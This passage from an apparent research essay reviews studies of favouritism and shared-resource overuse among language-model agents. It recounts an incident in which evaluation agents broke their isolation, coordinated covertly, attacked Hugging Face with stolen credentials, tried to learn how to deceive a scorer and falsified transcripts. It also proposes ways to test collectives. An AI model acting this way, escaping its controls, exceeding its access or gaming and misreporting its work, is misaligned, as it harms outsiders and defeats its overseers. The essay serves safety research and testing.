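These results come from a fairly small model after 200 training steps, with far less computing power than the leading companies use. Several results had not settled when training stopped. Agents had almost stopped spending tokens against the other team at step 165, but had partly resumed by step 180. In the public goods game, the model looked generous at step 100 and selfish at step 150. The scenarios were also text, with imaginary fish and tokens that had no effect on the model's reward. An agent may treat such a game as a question about how it should behave, and act differently when its choices determine its reward.

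Researchers could test the disputed claim by having two organisations share a limited supply of something both need for real tasks, such as computing time. Each organisation should be able to take part of the other's supply, and the instructions should not present this as wrong. Researchers could then compare how much an organisation takes when its members share a reward with how much it takes when each member has their own.

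## Other language-model collectives: group favouritism and the Hugging Face incident

That experiment would need its second arm, in which each member has its own reward, because language models may side with their group even without a shared reward. They learn from human writing, in which people often favour their own side, and a difficult task can give separate agents a reason to cooperate. If either is enough to make agents side with their group, a collective could take from outsiders without having learned to do so from a team reward.

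### Favouritism without a team reward

Psychologists test for favouritism with minimal groups. They sort people by something trivial and ask them to divide points or money between a member of their own group and a member of another. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reviews attempts to repeat this test with language models. Yan Leng and Yuan Yuan (2024) and Messi Lee (2026) found that models favoured their own arbitrary group when making a single division of this kind. In another of Lee's studies, agents interacted for 500 turns, and their trust in their own group was self-reinforcing.

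Zongwei Wang and colleagues (2026) also tracked bias over time in *When agents see humans as the outgroup*. People are the outsiders who matter most to anyone deploying an AI collective. According to Chen, neither long-running study separates the effect of the group label from the effect of what the agents have seen each other do. The single-division studies have a different weakness, because the agent gave up nothing by favouring its own group.

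Chen put eight agents into two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions of the same kind. In one version it had to give all ten points away, and in the other it could keep some. Chen measured favouritism as the points that went to the agent's own group minus those that went to the other group.

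When gpt-4.1-mini agents could keep nothing, the group label alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism, and ten rounds of shared history added 0.4. When they could keep points, the label alone produced only 1.8, and shared history added 3.8. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models. When agents could keep points, history increased favouritism in 13 of them, by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of those. Agents also favoured strangers who carried their group's label.

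History also changed how much the agents kept. Without it, they kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, while with it all but two models kept 2.8 or less. In GPT-5.6 Terra, label and history together produced favouritism of about 10, which is possible only if an agent keeps nothing and gives everything to its own side. This looks very much like acquisitiveness moving to the team, but the game did not reward agents for the points their group received, and Chen did not train the models.

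To find out which parts of the history mattered, Chen replaced the real rounds with invented ones. The table shows favouritism after four of these invented histories, when agents could keep points. A negative number means the agent favoured the other group.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Each group favoured itself, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
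|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do. Their behaviour reversed when the history did, which would not have happened if they had a fixed attachment to their own side. Stronger models also judged each individual by that individual's record, and Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards insiders.

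Copying can still sustain favouritism once it has started. When GPT-6 Astra played real rounds, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It had opened every game with an even split, so it had only fair behaviour to copy. If the first members of a collective favoured each other, later members would have favouritism to copy instead.

Chen also tested whether wealth attracts agents, by giving three groups unequal wealth and offering agents 2,304 chances to switch groups for free. Agents running on eight of the 15 models never accepted, and those on six others accepted at most 10% of the time. Members of the poorest group rarely moved to a richer one. However, agents' own wealth did not change when they switched, so switching brought no immediate gain.

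These results are limited as evidence about taking, because dividing points is different from seizing them. The size of the effect also depends on how Chen worded the instructions, and a plain-prose version removed the effect of history on gpt-4.1-mini. Chen makes the strong claim only for nine models. Some models may also have carried over habits from earlier training with other agents.

The results also don't show that favouritism comes from human writing. Chen argues that a model reciting what it had read about minimal groups would not have switched to favouring the other side. The tendency to follow a group could come from human writing, but a resemblance to people is weak evidence that it does. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In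 the closest model, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. But on one network, individual cooperation rates varied about two and a half times as much among people as among that model's agents, and the agents reacted differently to what their neighbours had done.

### Overusing a common stock

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without favouring any group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for a game in which each agent takes a single or double share of a common stock in each of 20 rounds. They asked for some strategies with words such as "altruistic" and others with words such as "selfish", so the agents' attitudes came from a prompt, not from a training reward.

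If every agent takes a single share, the group removes half the stock, which then grows back completely. If every agent takes a double share, the stock is gone after one round. The growth rule implies that the stock shrinks towards nothing unless more than two thirds of the agents take only a single share.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more. They scored each outcome from 0% (the worst possible total return) to 100% (the best). When agents played in groups of four, the final score was 91%, and 56% of users still chose the unselfish attitude. In groups of 64, the score was 15%, and 19% of users chose that attitude.

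Overuse occurred without a team reward, so having many agents and copying what succeeded were enough to cause it. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent earns the most could produce the same result by accident.

Instructions made a large difference. Groups that used only the unselfish strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every size up to 256 agents, but the equivalent strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only about 50% in groups of 64. As in most runs of Harvest, there were no outsiders whom the agents could harm or spare.

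### What the agents did to Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took from outsiders on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from each other, but they turned a shared software service into a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

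The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part. The agents used other people's login credentials, ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and copied private code and data. They also took over an application run by a customer of another company, Modal, and worked from there.

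Many of the agents didn't need the hidden codes by then, because agents on the board had found a way to work them out without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and wanted to learn how it worked so they could deceive it. METR judged that this seemed to be their main motive, more than stealing answers. OpenAI's technical report places more emphasis on the search for answers, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes both motives. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

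This conduct fits the definition of acquisitiveness because the agents harmed other people by taking things and kept taking after they had what the scorer required. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing access, credentials and information that might be useful to the collective. An instrumental incentive would produce this kind of behaviour. Heavy use by agents had also harmed their shared environment by crashing the software service a few days earlier.

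Inside the collective, the agents divided up the work and helped each other. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to learn something for the rest. These agents often had little to lose, since recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and one recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose. Cooperation sometimes broke down. In one case, an agent's programs held up the others' work, and the agent ignored their requests to pause.

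### Whether shared reward was the cause

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says it trains its frontier models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them, and believes the unauthorised collaboration grew out of this training. It also found that training had reinforced cheating and, in rare cases, the use of improvised channels between agents. But neither OpenAI's post nor the technical report's discussion of alignment says whether agents that worked together in training shared a reward. The incident is therefore evidence that agents in a collective cooperated in a way that harmed an outsider, but not that shared reward led them to do so.

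The task itself explains much of what happened. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A general way to deceive the scorer would have helped every agent that was stuck, so the agents had a common interest even though each had its own task to pass.

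Single agents had also tried to use other people's property before the attack. In May, one used someone else's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. The collective seems mainly to have extended what such an agent could do. METR thinks the collective reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have.

Conformity may explain why so many joined. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly took part. They realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they believed it would help the others and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent that had hesitated went ahead after another posted "GO" on the board. Chen found something similar in a test where a member of the group cheated. When the rest excused the cheater, agents on three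 models became much less willing to give up a point to disown the cheater.

Some agents refused to follow the group. One agent, quoted by OpenAI, called the attack "clearly unethical" and did not take part. Others took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems during the same evaluation. Running the model with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. Whatever the agents had learned from their training reward did not make them attack regardless of the setting.

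More work on the models could settle the question. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain with parts of the data removed. To isolate the effect of shared reward, investigators would need the same comparison as for Avalon-M1-Mini, with each agent rewarded for its own work.

### How to test a collective

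Developers can change how they test before they know the cause, first by testing the collective as a unit. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of starting an attack on its own. A developer who tests 100 agents separately has a 90% chance of seeing no attacks. If 1,200 agents run at once, there is a 70% chance that at least one starts an attack, and the others may join in if they can communicate.

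A test therefore needs about as many agents as the developer plans to run, because Willis and colleagues found very different outcomes in groups of four and 64. It should also account for communication channels that nobody provided. Running the same number of agents with and without a way to communicate would show how much of the taking depends on the agents acting collectively.

Agents also need to be tested with different partners and incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave groups of six agents a shared fund that protected their savings from a possible disaster. Four of the five models they tested paid in even when there was no risk of disaster and paying could only lose them money. Such a model looks cooperative when tested with copies of itself, but we can't tell from that test how it would act under a different incentive or with a less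 generous partner. In mixed groups, one agent that paid too little in the final round could make the whole group fail.

Developers should measure how the group's members behave and also compare the outside resources the group uses with what the task needs. These resources include computing time, storage, accounts, credentials and access to other systems. The group's score can't replace these measurements, because the attack on Hugging Face did nothing to raise it. The agents' own records aren't enough either, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The measurements should therefore come from systems that the agents can't alter.

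Someone also has to treat the agents' collective behaviour as a reason to stop an evaluation. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents that were using the software service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI now plans rules for escalating reports of unauthorised coordination between agents, and tools for halting a whole evaluation quickly.

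Finally, a test should include people and systems that the reward leaves out, at least in simulation, and record what they lose. The agents must have something to gain by taking from them, because Chen's results changed so much once being generous meant giving something up. The test should also check whether agents tell a human when others in the group cause harm, because Avalon-M1-Mini reported such harm less and less in two of its three scenarios.

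OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which would weaken one motive behind the July attack. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. But a team that learns to ignore unverified messages might also ignore a genuine complaint from someone it is harming. A developer could test for this by having a simulated outsider ask the team to stop.
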